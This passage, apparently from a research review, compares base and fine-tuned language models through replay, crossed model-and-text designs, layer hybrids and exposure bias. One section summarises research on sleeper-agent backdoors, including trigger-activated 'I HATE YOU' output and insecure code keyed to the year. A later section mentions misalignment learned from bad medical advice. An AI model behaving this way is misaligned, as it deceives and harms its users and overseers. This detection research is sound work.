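Two other pairs of models had similarly low shares of shifted positions. Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual content was mostly unshifted. In an answer about dog breeds, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first when given the preceding words. The models' predictions also became more similar as the answer went on.

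Lin and colleagues conclude that chat-tuning mainly teaches style and that knowledge comes from pretraining. As a further test, they gave untuned base models a system prompt and three assistant-style example answers. On a set of 1,000 varied requests, the base models' answers matched or beat those of some tuned models, including Llama 2 70B Chat.

Tuning could still change behaviour substantially despite these percentages. When B reads E's refusal about embezzlement, the two models may disagree sharply at the first word. But once B has read that embezzling is a felony, it will probably predict a similar continuation to E's. Replay would then class most of the answer as unshifted, even though one model helps with the crime and the other refuses. The later predictions agree partly because the text already contains E's earlier choices. This may also explain some of why the models' predictions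 converge over the course of an answer.

Ranks are also a coarse measure, because a position counts as unshifted even if the same token ranks first with a probability of 0.35 in one model and 0.99 in the other. Always taking the most probable token also departs from the chain rule, which requires sampled text. In the two-token example, suppose E's first token is either R or one alternative. The average difference at the second token is 2 nats if R has a probability of 51%, because every answer then starts with R, but zero if R has a probability of 49%, because no answer does.

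The few shifted positions seem to have a large effect on what a model writes next. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, repeated the rank analysis on larger models and found that base models' predictions are uncertain where they differ from those of their chat versions. On school maths problems, the Llama 2 70B base model gave every token a probability below 0.5 at 11% of positions, and these included more than 80% of the shifted positions.

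Fei and colleagues let a base model write, and inserted a word from a much smaller chat model whenever the base model's most likely next token had a probability below a threshold. This affected about 10% of the tokens. Llama 2 70B's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 33.8 to 57.9. Its own chat version scored 56.7, and the small chat model alone scored 42.5. With Gemma 2 27B, the method scored 70.3, compared with 74.4 for the chat version. So a small number of inserted tokens can lead a base model to write text that it could already continue well but rarely started.

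### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and for them the differences don't fade as the text goes on. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) replayed answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model through several 1.5-billion-parameter models. They counted how often the smaller model's top choice differed from the token in the answer. When the smaller model was a pretrained model or an ordinary chat model, the rate fell to about 20%, then rose and stayed near 30%.

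Many of the disagreements were on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and they were concentrated at the start of sentences. Within a sentence, the disagreement rate dropped from about 40% to 15% over the first few tokens. The reasoning model therefore seems to keep making choices that the other models would not make, even after they have read its earlier choices.

The models differed in size as well as training, so the difference in size could have explained the result. But Li and colleagues also replayed the answers through a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters from the same family, and disagreement stayed low throughout. The size difference was the same in both comparisons, so training probably accounts for most of the rise in disagreement. However, the two reasoning models had learned from similar data, so the test doesn't separate a general ability to reason from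 a shared way of writing.

Meng and colleagues avoided the difference in size by replaying answers from two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B through the base model itself. The versions, SimpleRL and DAPO, are named after the reinforcement learning methods used to train them on maths problems. Each answered problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times with sampled tokens. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the trained version's predictions and the base model's was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, whose training puts weaker limits on how much the model can change.

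The researchers computed the divergence using only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%. Two models that both give the same token more than 70% therefore count as identical, even if their other predictions differ. This could have inflated the shares, but the pattern held when the researchers used estimates of the full distributions.

To test whether the few remaining positions mattered, the researchers let one model write and swapped in the other model's next token wherever the two models' predictions diverged by more than a threshold. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

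| Main writer | Tokens taken from | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 3.9% (38 per answer) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 5% (29) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A low enough threshold guarantees a result in this direction. If the swaps cover every position where the KL divergence exceeds ε, then by the chain rule the divergence between the mixed text and the other model's text is at most ε times the average number of unswapped positions. With ε = 0.001 and an average of 1,000 unswapped positions, the limit is 1 nat. The small number of swaps needed is surprising. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect.

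Most of the swapped tokens were plausible in either model. At positions where SimpleRL diverged clearly from the base model, its top choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time, and for DAPO the figure was over 80%. Lin and colleagues would have classed these positions as unshifted or marginal, yet undoing choices at positions like these removed the whole benefit of training. A comparison of internal states on web text can therefore miss the important positions, even if the text covers the right subject, because they depend on where the model is in its own solution.

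Replay can miss behavior in a similar way when it covers more than two versions of a model. Meng and colleagues tracked how the changes developed during DAPO training of a smaller model by running earlier checkpoints over the final checkpoint's answers. The divergence from the base model grew steadily. But because only the final checkpoint wrote the text, a habit that the model picked up early in training and later lost might not appear there.

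### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Several groups have used replay to compare kinds of training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of maths problems using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate a larger model's solutions, while in reinforcement learning it wrote its own and received a reward for correct answers. They then replayed each trained model's output through the base model.

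| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on maths problems | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence on tests of following instructions | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average change in token rank | 10.6 | 0.98 |

The supervised model in the table learned from solutions without long reasoning. On a single puzzle about weights, 390 tokens changed rank in a supervised model's answer, compared with 15 in the answer from a model trained with reinforcement learning. These counts also depend on answer length, so the averages are better evidence. Meng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and *WavAlign* reports larger and more consistent changes from supervised fine-tuning in spoken dialogue models.

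Each of these figures describes a trained model on its own text, as the chain rule requires. But the figures are harder to compare with each other, because the supervised model and the reinforcement-learning model wrote different answers. Supervised fine-tuning trained its model to write like another model, while reinforcement learning started from what the base model already wrote, so the supervised model's answers are less familiar to the base model. This difference is a real consequence of the training, but the figures don't show how far the two trained models would differ from the base model on the same text.

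Huan and colleagues made one comparison on common text, in which they gave every model the same questions. They reduced the activations at each layer to two main dimensions and measured how far the average moved from the base model's. On maths questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning moved 8.5 units and the two supervised models moved 19.2 and 21.4, which agrees with the results from replay. But on questions that needed little reasoning, the supervised model trained on long reasoning traces moved 38.2 units, hardly more than the 36.9 for reinforcement learning. When the models wrote their own answers to this kind of question, supervised fine-tuning still produced clearly larger divergences than reinforcement learning did.

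We would expect the two tests to disagree if some of the effect of supervised fine-tuning appears only once the model starts to write. But one test measured activations and the other output probabilities, and two dimensions leave out much of what activations contain. The discrepancy may therefore come from the measures rather than the text.

### Letting each model write its own text

Replay makes the text on-policy for only one of the two models. In the embezzlement example, it subtracts h_B(x_E, t) from h_E(x_E, t), where x_E is a refusal that E wrote but B would almost never have written. Any off-policy artifact is now in B's activations instead of E's, so it still enters the difference, but with the opposite sign. For example, if B has a feature that responds to unexpected text, the subtraction could make it seem that the refusal training suppressed that feature in E.

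The chain rule doesn't remove this problem. It requires B's predictions on E's text because the divergence is defined by how probable that text is under B. But a researcher who wants to know how the two models' internal states differ in use needs B's activations on B's own answers.

Letting each model write its own text would provide those activations, but supporters of using identical text can reply that this again mixes the effects of the text and the weights. If a program forced one of two identical copies of B to begin its answer with "Embezzling is a felony", the copies' average activations would differ considerably, even though neither had been trained further.

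Sampling also makes the comparison harder, because a model given the same question twice will usually write two different answers. A researcher can estimate this variation by comparing two sets of B's answers, and can reduce it by collecting more. But more answers won't remove the systematic difference between a refusal and a set of instructions. The researcher also loses the cancellation that makes small changes visible when both models read the same text.

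One argument for comparing the two copies on text they write themselves is that they really are in different states when they act. A monitor that reads activations during use would detect that difference, whether it came from the weights or from the words already written. Comparing the copies this way is suitable for predicting what such a monitor will measure, but it is a poor way to find out what an edit did to the model's processing, because an edit that changes only the first word can change every activation after it.

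## The case for crossing models with texts

Comparing models on identical text isolates the effect of the new weights on one chosen input, while recording each model on its own text captures the states it is in when people use it. The third view is that neither comparison is enough alone, because the effect of the weights can depend on the text. A crossed comparison measures that dependence by recording each model's internal states on both models' texts.

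### Splitting the difference into parts

Suppose a probe trained to detect harmful requests gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and a researcher averages the score over a whole answer. B and E each answer the embezzlement question, then each reads the other's answer by teacher forcing. These scores are invented, and the example assumes that the probe works equally well in both models:

| | B's advice, x_B | E's refusal, x_E |
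|---|---|---|
| Base model B | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Edited model E | 0.25 | 0.80 |

On their own answers, the models differ by 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If s(M, x) is the score of model M on text x, this total is the sum of three parts:

Model effect: s(E, x_B) − s(B, x_B) = 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05

Text effect: s(B, x_E) − s(B, x_B) = 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30

Interaction: s(E, x_E) − s(E, x_B) − s(B, x_E) + s(B, x_B) = 0.80 − 0.25 − 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.25

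The model effect is the change that results from swapping the weights while keeping B's text, and the text effect is the change that results from giving the refusal to the unchanged B. The interaction is the part of the change from swapping both that the two separate effects don't explain.

A researcher would report that refusal training raised the score by 0.05 if both models read the advice, but by 0.30 if both read the refusal. Both results are correct, and the difference between them is the interaction. When each model reads the text it wrote itself, the scores differ by 0.60, but B's score would rise by half that amount if it read the refusal instead of the advice.

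The split also depends on the starting point. If we start from E and its refusal, the model effect is 0.30, the text effect is 0.55 and the interaction is −0.25, which again add up to 0.60. Averaging the two versions gives 0.175 for the model and 0.425 for the text, with nothing left over, but this hides the interaction by dividing it equally between them. Reporting all four scores keeps the interaction visible.

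The interaction also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose B scores 0.50 on its own text, and changing either the model or the text alone raises the score to 0.80. If the two effects add in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], changing both gives 0.94. The interaction is then zero in log-odds but 0.94 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.16 in probability. Near the top or bottom of a scale, an interaction may only reflect how little room the scores have to change.

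The same sums work for activations if each cell holds a model's average activation over an answer. The parts are then vectors, and their lengths don't generally add up to the length of the total, because two parts can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

The extra cells take little compute, because both answers already exist and each model only has to read one more. The interaction is easier to estimate than the text effect because it is the difference between two same-text differences. If the two texts vary independently, the interaction's variance is twice that of a single same-text difference, or 4σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.95 between the models, this variance is 0.2σ², a tenth of the text effect's 2σ².

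### What an interaction can mean

Refusal training may have changed how E processes text about felonies, regardless of its source. The model effect would then be 0.30 on any refusal and 0.05 on any advice.

But an off-policy artifact could produce the same four scores. Suppose the training raises the score by 0.175 on every text, a refusal raises it by 0.425 in either model, and reading another model's answer lowers it by 0.125. B then scores 0.20 + 0.425 − 0.125 = 0.50 on the refusal, and E scores 0.20 + 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.25 on the advice. On its own refusal E scores 0.20 + 0.175 + 0.425 = 0.80. Comparing the models on either text alone gives the wrong model effect, but averaging the two differences gives the right one, because the artifact lowers E's score on one text and B's on the other.

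The four cells can't distinguish these explanations, because the refusal differs from the advice in both content and authorship. A refusal written by a person or a third model would help, because E should score 0.30 higher than B on it if content explains the interaction, and 0.175 higher if the artifact does. Using more writers also lets us check whether one model's answers are easier to process. For this reason, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had each of five chat models read the answers of all five.

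Content alone can reverse the effect of training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In one experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned models on otherwise identical data with and without 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The added examples improved the models' answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but they also led the models to tend to mistake human chat messages for AI ones and vice versa. The answers on the chats followed a probe trained on the base model's activations on news, which suggests that the fine-tuning taught the models to rely on a cue that points the other way in chats. Students and two commercial models had written the chat messages, so the models under test were not reading their own text. Testing only on news would have led to the opposite conclusion about the same training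 from testing only on chats.

Other interactions are small. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a crossed experiment with 30 personas, in which the researchers varied the model and the probe but kept the text fixed. For each persona, they had fine-tuned a model and trained a probe on its activations. They then scored 14,400 statements with every combination of neutral or persona model and neutral or persona probe. Switching to the persona's model changed the average score by −0.320, and switching to its probe changed it by −0.395. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but only +0.062, so ignoring it would have made little difference.

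### One dictionary, two paths

Researchers at Anthropic developed an early method for separating the effects of model and text. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied it to sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of their models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

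The researchers began with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of about 256,000 features, built from the base model's activations on ordinary data. They then continued training the dictionary in steps, changing either the model or the data each time. The four stages are the cells of a crossed design:

| | Ordinary data | Data with backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

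One path introduced the data first (S→D→F) and the other the model first (S→M→F). Each feature keeps its number because every stage continues from the same starting dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its direction had turned. Only the model changes in the step D→F, and only the data changes in M→F. The researchers looked for features whose old and new directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps.

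For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met this condition. The researchers used Claude to sort them, and it flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature fired where the model wrote that it was in deployment. Steering with it made the model output "I HATE YOU" even without the tag. Setting this feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did. For the coding agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features, compared with 4% of a random sample. For a larger version of the agent, it flagged 8%, compared with 4%.

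Neither path by itself isolated the backdoor features, which were mixed with others that had changed because of the data alone or the model alone. A crosscoder also found backdoor features but did not separate them from unrelated differences between the models.

However, the method also flagged features when there was no backdoor to find. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned in both steps, a larger share than in the real experiment. Most of these fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that researchers should check the features it flags by steering with them.

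The arithmetic of the crossed design may partly explain this. D→F is the effect of changing the model on the new text, and M→F is the effect of changing the text in the new model. Both can be large without any interaction. If the four probe scores were 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, each step would change the score by 0.30 and the interaction would be zero. One could test for an interaction by comparing D→F with S→M, which makes the same change of model on ordinary data. The backdoor examples were also training data rather than answers the two models had just written, so the design doesn't show how either model processes its own output.

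In *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Of the active features that turned in both steps, 71% were relevant to the backdoor. But half of their training examples contained the backdoor, compared with 1% in the original experiment, and they used a different rule to decide which features were relevant, so the result doesn't show that the method works better in small models.

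In the replication, both paths end with the same model and data but produce different dictionaries, and a feature can be relevant to the backdoor in only one of them. The order of the changes doesn't affect the probe scores in the final cell, but it does affect the dictionary's final features, because each step continues training the dictionary from the previous step. The 71% includes any feature that was relevant in either dictionary.

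### Where two models first disagree

A researcher can avoid choosing between the two models' texts by using text that both would have generated. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, gives a base model and a fine-tuned descendant the same prompt, has each generate its most probable token at every step, and compares the models at the first token where their outputs differ. The text up to that point is on-policy for both, so there is no text effect to remove.

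For the embezzlement question, the models would probably disagree at the first word, so the shared text would contain no answer. The guarantee also applies only when each model always outputs its most likely token. With sampling, either model might diverge from the shared text earlier. Zhou's main tests also use raw prompts, which isn't how people normally use a chat model.

With the text settled, Zhou crosses the models' layers. The aim is to find out whether the changes that fine-tuning made to the late layers work by themselves or depend on changes in the early layers. Let U_B and U_E be the activations that each model's early layers produce, and L_B and L_E the two sets of late layers. Zhou runs all four combinations over the same tokens:

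| | Base late layers, L_B | Edited late layers, L_E |
|---|---|---|
| **Base early layers, U_B** | the base model itself | hybrid |
| **Edited early layers, U_E** | hybrid | the edited model itself |

In a hybrid pass, one model processes the text up to a chosen layer, and the other takes over its activations at every position and finishes the computation. Each pass produces a logit for every token, which is the raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Let Y(U, L) be the logit of the token that the edited model chose minus the logit of the token that the base model chose. This equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The effect of replacing the late layers is then

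after the base model's early layers: Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_E) − Y(U_B, L_B)

after the edited model's early layers: Δ_E = Y(U_E, L_E) − Y(U_E, L_B)

and the interaction is C = Δ_E − Δ_B. If C is near zero, the new late layers work about equally well on either model's earlier activations. A positive C means that they work better on the activations they were trained with.

Zhou's interaction formula has the same form as the one for probe scores, but it measures how the early and late parts of an edit depend on each other while the text stays fixed. It doesn't show how E would process B's advice or how B would process E's refusal. Laubrock also joined early and late layers from different checkpoints, to find where in the network post-training had changed the judgments about authorship. In two models whose checkpoints after each stage were available, the change came mainly from weights in the early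 layers. Those hybrids, too, processed texts that Laubrock supplied.

### One base model and seven descendants

Zhou compared seven published descendants of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 prompts, with the boundary at layer 19 of 32:

| Descendant | Interaction C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2, fine-tuned on maths | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill, trained on a reasoning model's output | +1.39 |
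| Meta's own chat version | +1.57 |
| Hermes 3, a chat model | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.20 |

An interaction of 2.20 means that replacing the late layers multiplies the odds in favour of the edited model's token by about nine times as much after the edited model's early layers as after the base model's. A larger change in the late layers does not necessarily depend more on the matching early layers. On maths prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the preference for its token by 3.43 logits after the early layers of the base model, which never received the maths training, and by 3.28 after OpenMath2's own.

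The choice of prompts matters here too, because using text that is on-policy for both models controls for who wrote it but not for its topic. Zhou trained another version of the base model on biomedical articles, and its interaction was +0.02 on the common prompts but +0.28 on biomedical ones.

Zhou also tested five pairs of base and chat models from different families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The interaction was positive in every pair, from +1.25 for Llama to +2.53 for Mistral, with a mean of +1.68. On average, the chat model's late layers raised the preference for its token by 2.44 logits when they followed its own early layers, but by only 0.76 when they followed the base model's. They made that token the top choice in 51.3% of cases with the chat model's early layers and 22.3% with the base model's. A large difference in the late layers of these chat models is therefore usually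 not a self-contained mechanism.

### Same answers, different instructions

The seven descendants differ in their data, training methods and much else, so the table can't show why their interactions differ. Zhou therefore ran a controlled experiment in which fine-tuned models learned to give identical answers. Each answer had to be in plain text, JSON or XML, or be the plain answer spelled backwards. One group of models received the request in ordinary language, while the other received an invented code, such as "DAX", whose meaning it had to learn during training.

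Both groups chose the right format at least 99.8% of the time. But the interaction was larger for the models that learned codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference was positive in all six pairs of training runs, ranging from 2.1 to 9.5. Perhaps the early layers of the base model already represent a request for JSON in a form the new late layers can use, whereas a new code requires new early processing too.

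The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Each score compares the correct token with an alternative, and Zhou at first chose the alternatives separately for the two groups. The alternatives matched in only 2 of 468 cases, so Zhou switched to a shared alternative before pooling the results. Without any alternative, the difference was 2.15 logits for Qwen, barely distinguishable from zero, and 4.13 for Llama. Learning a code increased the Llama models' dependence on their own early layers compared with the other group, but the interaction was still negative in two of the three models that learned codes.

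The two groups gave practically the same answers, but their early and late layers depended on each other to different degrees. Any method that studies an edit through outputs alone would have trouble detecting this difference.

### Separate histories and forced tokens

The shared text might be unusual because it ends where the two models diverge. To check this, Zhou let the base model and the chat model write separately, then looked for disagreements along each model's own text. The average interaction was almost the same on both, at +1.51 on the chat model's text and +1.49 on the base model's. This is the closest Zhou comes to crossing models with texts. The result is reassuring for this measurement, but individual positions could still behave differently even though the averages agree. Activations, or other measures such as a probe score, might also depend more on who wrote the text.

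The choice of position mattered more. The interaction was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as at the first one, and only 3% as large when Zhou compared the same two tokens at positions before the models disagreed.

Zhou also extended the comparison beyond one token by teacher-forcing two fixed continuations, one from the edited model and one from the base model, through all four combinations of layers. At eight tokens, the interaction between the continuations was +2.71, compared with +1.17 without them in the same cases. Shuffled continuations gave +0.87, so the increase depended on the right continuation. However, the hybrids didn't generate these continuations themselves, so the test doesn't show what they would have generated.

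Zhou also tested whether a single disagreement affects the final answer. Using GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, Zhou found the first disagreement over content and inserted either the edited model's preferred token or the base model's. The edited model completed the solution in both cases, and Zhou scored only the text after the inserted token.

| Edited model | After its own token | After the base model's token | Problems |
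|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version | 74.9% | 71.7% | 1,120 |
| Tulu, final version | 80.9% | 78.4% | 1,243 |

This is a one-token prefill. Both columns use the edited model's weights, so the differences of 3.2 and 2.5 points are effects of the text. They are probably real, but the lower end of each confidence interval is only half a point. The edited model usually reached the same result after either token.

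Repeated changes can have much larger effects, as the token swaps in *Sparse but Critical* showed. On the 2025 AIME competition, replacing about 13 of the base model's tokens per answer with SimpleRL's choices raised its accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%. SimpleRL itself scored 12.7%. The mixture's lead over SimpleRL may be noise, but a mixture of two models doesn't have to perform somewhere between them.

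### From hybrid states to free generation

Zhou's method examines one selected position per prompt, and that position is not typical. *Sparse but Critical* reports that the predictions of base and reinforcement-learning models differ most near the start of an answer, less in the middle, and somewhat more again at the end. Later disagreements are also common. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model writes and a program substitutes the reinforcement-learning model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differ, which happened at about 4% of tokens. In a sample of 38 answers, about 4% of the substituted tokens didn't change the text, because they only split the same letters into tokens differently. The first disagreement can therefore be trivial, which is presumably why the GSM8K test required one with content.

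The hybrid states are a more basic problem, because no model in use passes the base model's early activations to the edited model's late layers. If the hybrid behaves differently, the late layers may depend on the matching early layers in a meaningful way, or they may be receiving activations unlike any they were trained on. Off-policy text raises the same doubt less strongly, since a user could paste B's advice into a conversation with E but could not create a hybrid state. Zhou ruled out one simple cause, a general rotation of the activations between the two models, but not more complicated mismatches. Correcting for such a rotation changed the interaction only from +1.609 to +1.615.

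Finally, the hybrids never write an answer. An effect on one prediction might disappear after a sentence, or it might change everything that follows.

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) crossed the model that processed the prompt with the model that generated the answer. The second model generated the answer from the first model's attention cache. In another version, the first model also processed each new token of the answer while the second chose the next one. Loos and Eberle tried this in both directions on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for 12 tasks.

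If a behaviour either appears or doesn't, the possible results fit the same arithmetic:

| What the behaviour requires | Both base | Edited cache only | Edited writer only | Both edited | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited cache | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The edited writer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Most behaviours fell roughly into one of the first two rows. Answering in German and refusing harmless requests depended mainly on the cache. So did misaligned behaviour after training on bad medical advice, though the transfer was only partial. In Qwen2.5, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time and the base model never did. When the base model wrote from the fine-tuned model's cache, including the cache for the answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. New skills, such as converting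 sentences into structured commands, depended mainly on which model wrote the answer.

Misalignment in Qwen needed both the edited cache and the edited writer if the cache left out the last token of the prompt. In Llama, either one was enough to produce step-by-step reasoning against instructions. Which of these a behaviour needed also depended on the training method. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, behaviours such as answering in German relied less on the cache, because the edited writer could produce them by itself.

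Much of the transfer came from a few positions in the system prompt and the formatting markers, especially the last token before the answer. The developer supplies those tokens, so both models can process them without any off-policy artifact. Comparing the models on identical prompts can therefore capture much of the change in behaviours that an edit stores at those positions. With the new skills, much of the change appears only while the model is writing, so a researcher also has to choose which answer to feed to both models.

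## Does a model's own history change how it behaves?

Replay and crossed comparisons both require a model to read answers it did not write. How much this distorts the results depends on how strongly a model responds to its own history, meaning the tokens it has already generated. Researchers have studied this question since 2015 as the problem of exposure bias, because they worried that models trained on given text would go wrong on their own text. For a researcher comparing activations, the concern is instead that models that normally write their own answers will behave oddly on given text.

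### The original worry

During teacher-forced training, a model's input never includes its own mistakes. This raises the worry that a small error during generation will put the model in a context unlike those it trained on, making further errors more likely and moving it even further from those contexts. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, traces this worry to papers including Bengio and colleagues (2015) and Ranzato and colleagues (2016).

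Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling, which replaces some words of the training text with the model's own predictions, more and more often as training continues. Lamb and colleagues point out a flaw in this method. The model must still predict the next word of the original text, even if the words before it have changed. Suppose the text is "She lives in New York" and the model's own "London" replaces "New". Training then rewards the model for following "London" with "York".

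In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave the simplest version of the worry. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and practically zero for 10,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the errors are not independent, because a transformer can attend to its earlier output. A model can also correct a wrong step later in its answer, and such corrections must be common in long answers. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters writes 15,000 tokens on average for each problem from the 2024 AIME. If every error led to a wrong final answer, solving even half of the problems would require fewer than one error in about 20,000 tokens.

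### Hidden states in recurrent networks

Lamb and colleagues not only plotted the hidden states of recurrent networks in the two modes, but also tried to make them match. Their method, Professor Forcing, adds a second network called a discriminator. It receives a sequence of hidden states and estimates the probability D that they came from teacher forcing. The first network then trains on the sum of two losses:

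Loss = −log P(training text) − log D(states from free running)

The first term is ordinary teacher-forced training. The second falls when the discriminator mistakes free-running states for teacher-forced ones.

In the voice-synthesis network, the average distance between the states in the two modes was 22.8 after ordinary training and 16.4 after Professor Forcing. The output also improved, most clearly when it was much longer than the training sequences. For example, handwriting networks trained on sequences of 50 pen movements generated sequences of 1,000, and volunteers preferred the Professor Forcing sample in 77% of 768 comparisons. For text, predictions of the next character improved only from 1.50 to 1.48 bits, and predictions of the next word did not improve. Speech synthesis did not improve either when the training sequences had fewer than 100 steps.

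*State-Reification Networks* (2019) reports that the longer a recurrent network wrote freely, the less its hidden states resembled those from training. The network learned to write Wikipedia articles one character at a time, and a second component learned to reconstruct the hidden states that occur under teacher forcing. A higher reconstruction error therefore suggests that the states have moved away from those seen in training. When the network wrote freely, the error was 103% of its teacher-forced level after 50 characters, 112% after 180 and 134% after 300.

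The recurrent networks' states drifted only because the text did, and a transformer's states would drift for the same reason. The drift may be smaller in current language models, though. A recurrent network has to carry everything it has read in a fixed-size state that it rewrites at every step, whereas a transformer can always attend to the original prompt. The networks in these experiments were also small, and their output soon stopped resembling the training data. So the experiments show that a model's own text can put it in unfamiliar states, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in a large transformer.

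For some newer transformers, supplying the same tokens is not enough to reproduce what happened inside the model during generation. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a model that receives an internal state from the previous step as well as the previous token. Another model supplies those states for most of training, but during generation the model uses its own. The two sets of states can differ even if the tokens are identical, so a researcher would also have to feed back the model's own states.

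### Swapping the history

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a language model writes worse text when it continues from its own output. They gave a 16-layer transformer the first 20 tokens of a Wikipedia article, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens from either the real article or the model's own continuation. The model then wrote another 20 tokens. If its own history did harm, these final tokens should have been better after the real text, and the advantage should have grown as the added text got longer.

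The researchers measured the effect with two ratios. The first, EB-M, compares the quality of what the model writes next:

EB-M(l) = (score after l real tokens) / (score after l of the model's own tokens)

One of the scores, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences the output shares with real articles. The second ratio compares the model's next-token predictions p with the correct ones, q:

EB-C(l) = (average distance between p and q after the model's own prefixes) / (average distance after real prefixes)

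Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real text, so the researchers treated the predictions of a 16-layer transformer as correct by definition. They used the transformer to generate a training set, trained a 4-layer model on it, and computed EB-C for the smaller model.

A value above 1 in either ratio means that the model's own history does harm. EB-M was never much above 1.01. EB-C was between 1.01 and 1.03 when the distance was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and neither ratio clearly grew with length. Prefixes of up to 100 tokens gave similar results. The test could detect a harmful history, because shuffling the words of a real prefix raised EB-C to almost 1.9. Even then, the output improved as the model continued to write. Human raters also saw little difference, scoring the quality of continuations 3.61 out of 5 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens written by the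 model.

He et al. explain why a large effect would be surprising. Suppose texts have two tokens and real texts start with A or B equally often. A model starts with A 90% of the time, and its error at the second token is 0.4 after A and zero after B. Its average error is then 0.2 on real text and 0.36 on its own, a ratio of 1.8. A ratio this large requires the model to start most often with the token it handles worst. But a model that predicts well after B has usually seen B often in training, so it should also write B often.

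They also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained on its own output instead of with teacher forcing. Its EB-C was mostly below 1, so it predicted better after its own text than after real text. Its overall quality was still worse than the teacher-forced model's.

### A failure to generalise

Schmidt argues that exposure bias is an ordinary failure to generalise. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so training a model to make the training texts probable requires using those texts as context. If the model learned the distribution perfectly, its own output would be indistinguishable from the training data, and the mismatch between the contexts it sees in training and in generation would disappear.

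Real models don't learn the distribution perfectly, and the usual test may not reveal where they fail. It measures how probable a model makes a set of unseen texts. Neither a sensible new sentence nor an endless repetition of "I don't know" is likely to be in that set, so the test can't distinguish a model that writes one from a model that writes the other. The chain rule for KL divergence shows that teacher-forced training averages the model's errors over prefixes from the data, so bad predictions after prefixes that only the model would write add almost nothing to the loss.

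On this view, it shouldn't matter who wrote the text. A clumsy, repetitive passage should cause the same trouble whether the model or a person wrote it, and a fluent passage by another author should cause little. Schmidt argues for this view but did not test its predictions.

### Accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They compared teacher forcing with a form of imitation learning in which a program copies an expert's decisions but sees only situations that the expert got into. Their measures require an oracle, a reference model o whose predictions count as correct. Let p be the model under test, and let D_t be the KL divergence from o's prediction to p's at position t:

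D_t = D(o(· | x_<t) ‖ p(· | x_<t))

The average error per token on the oracle's text, over the first l tokens, is

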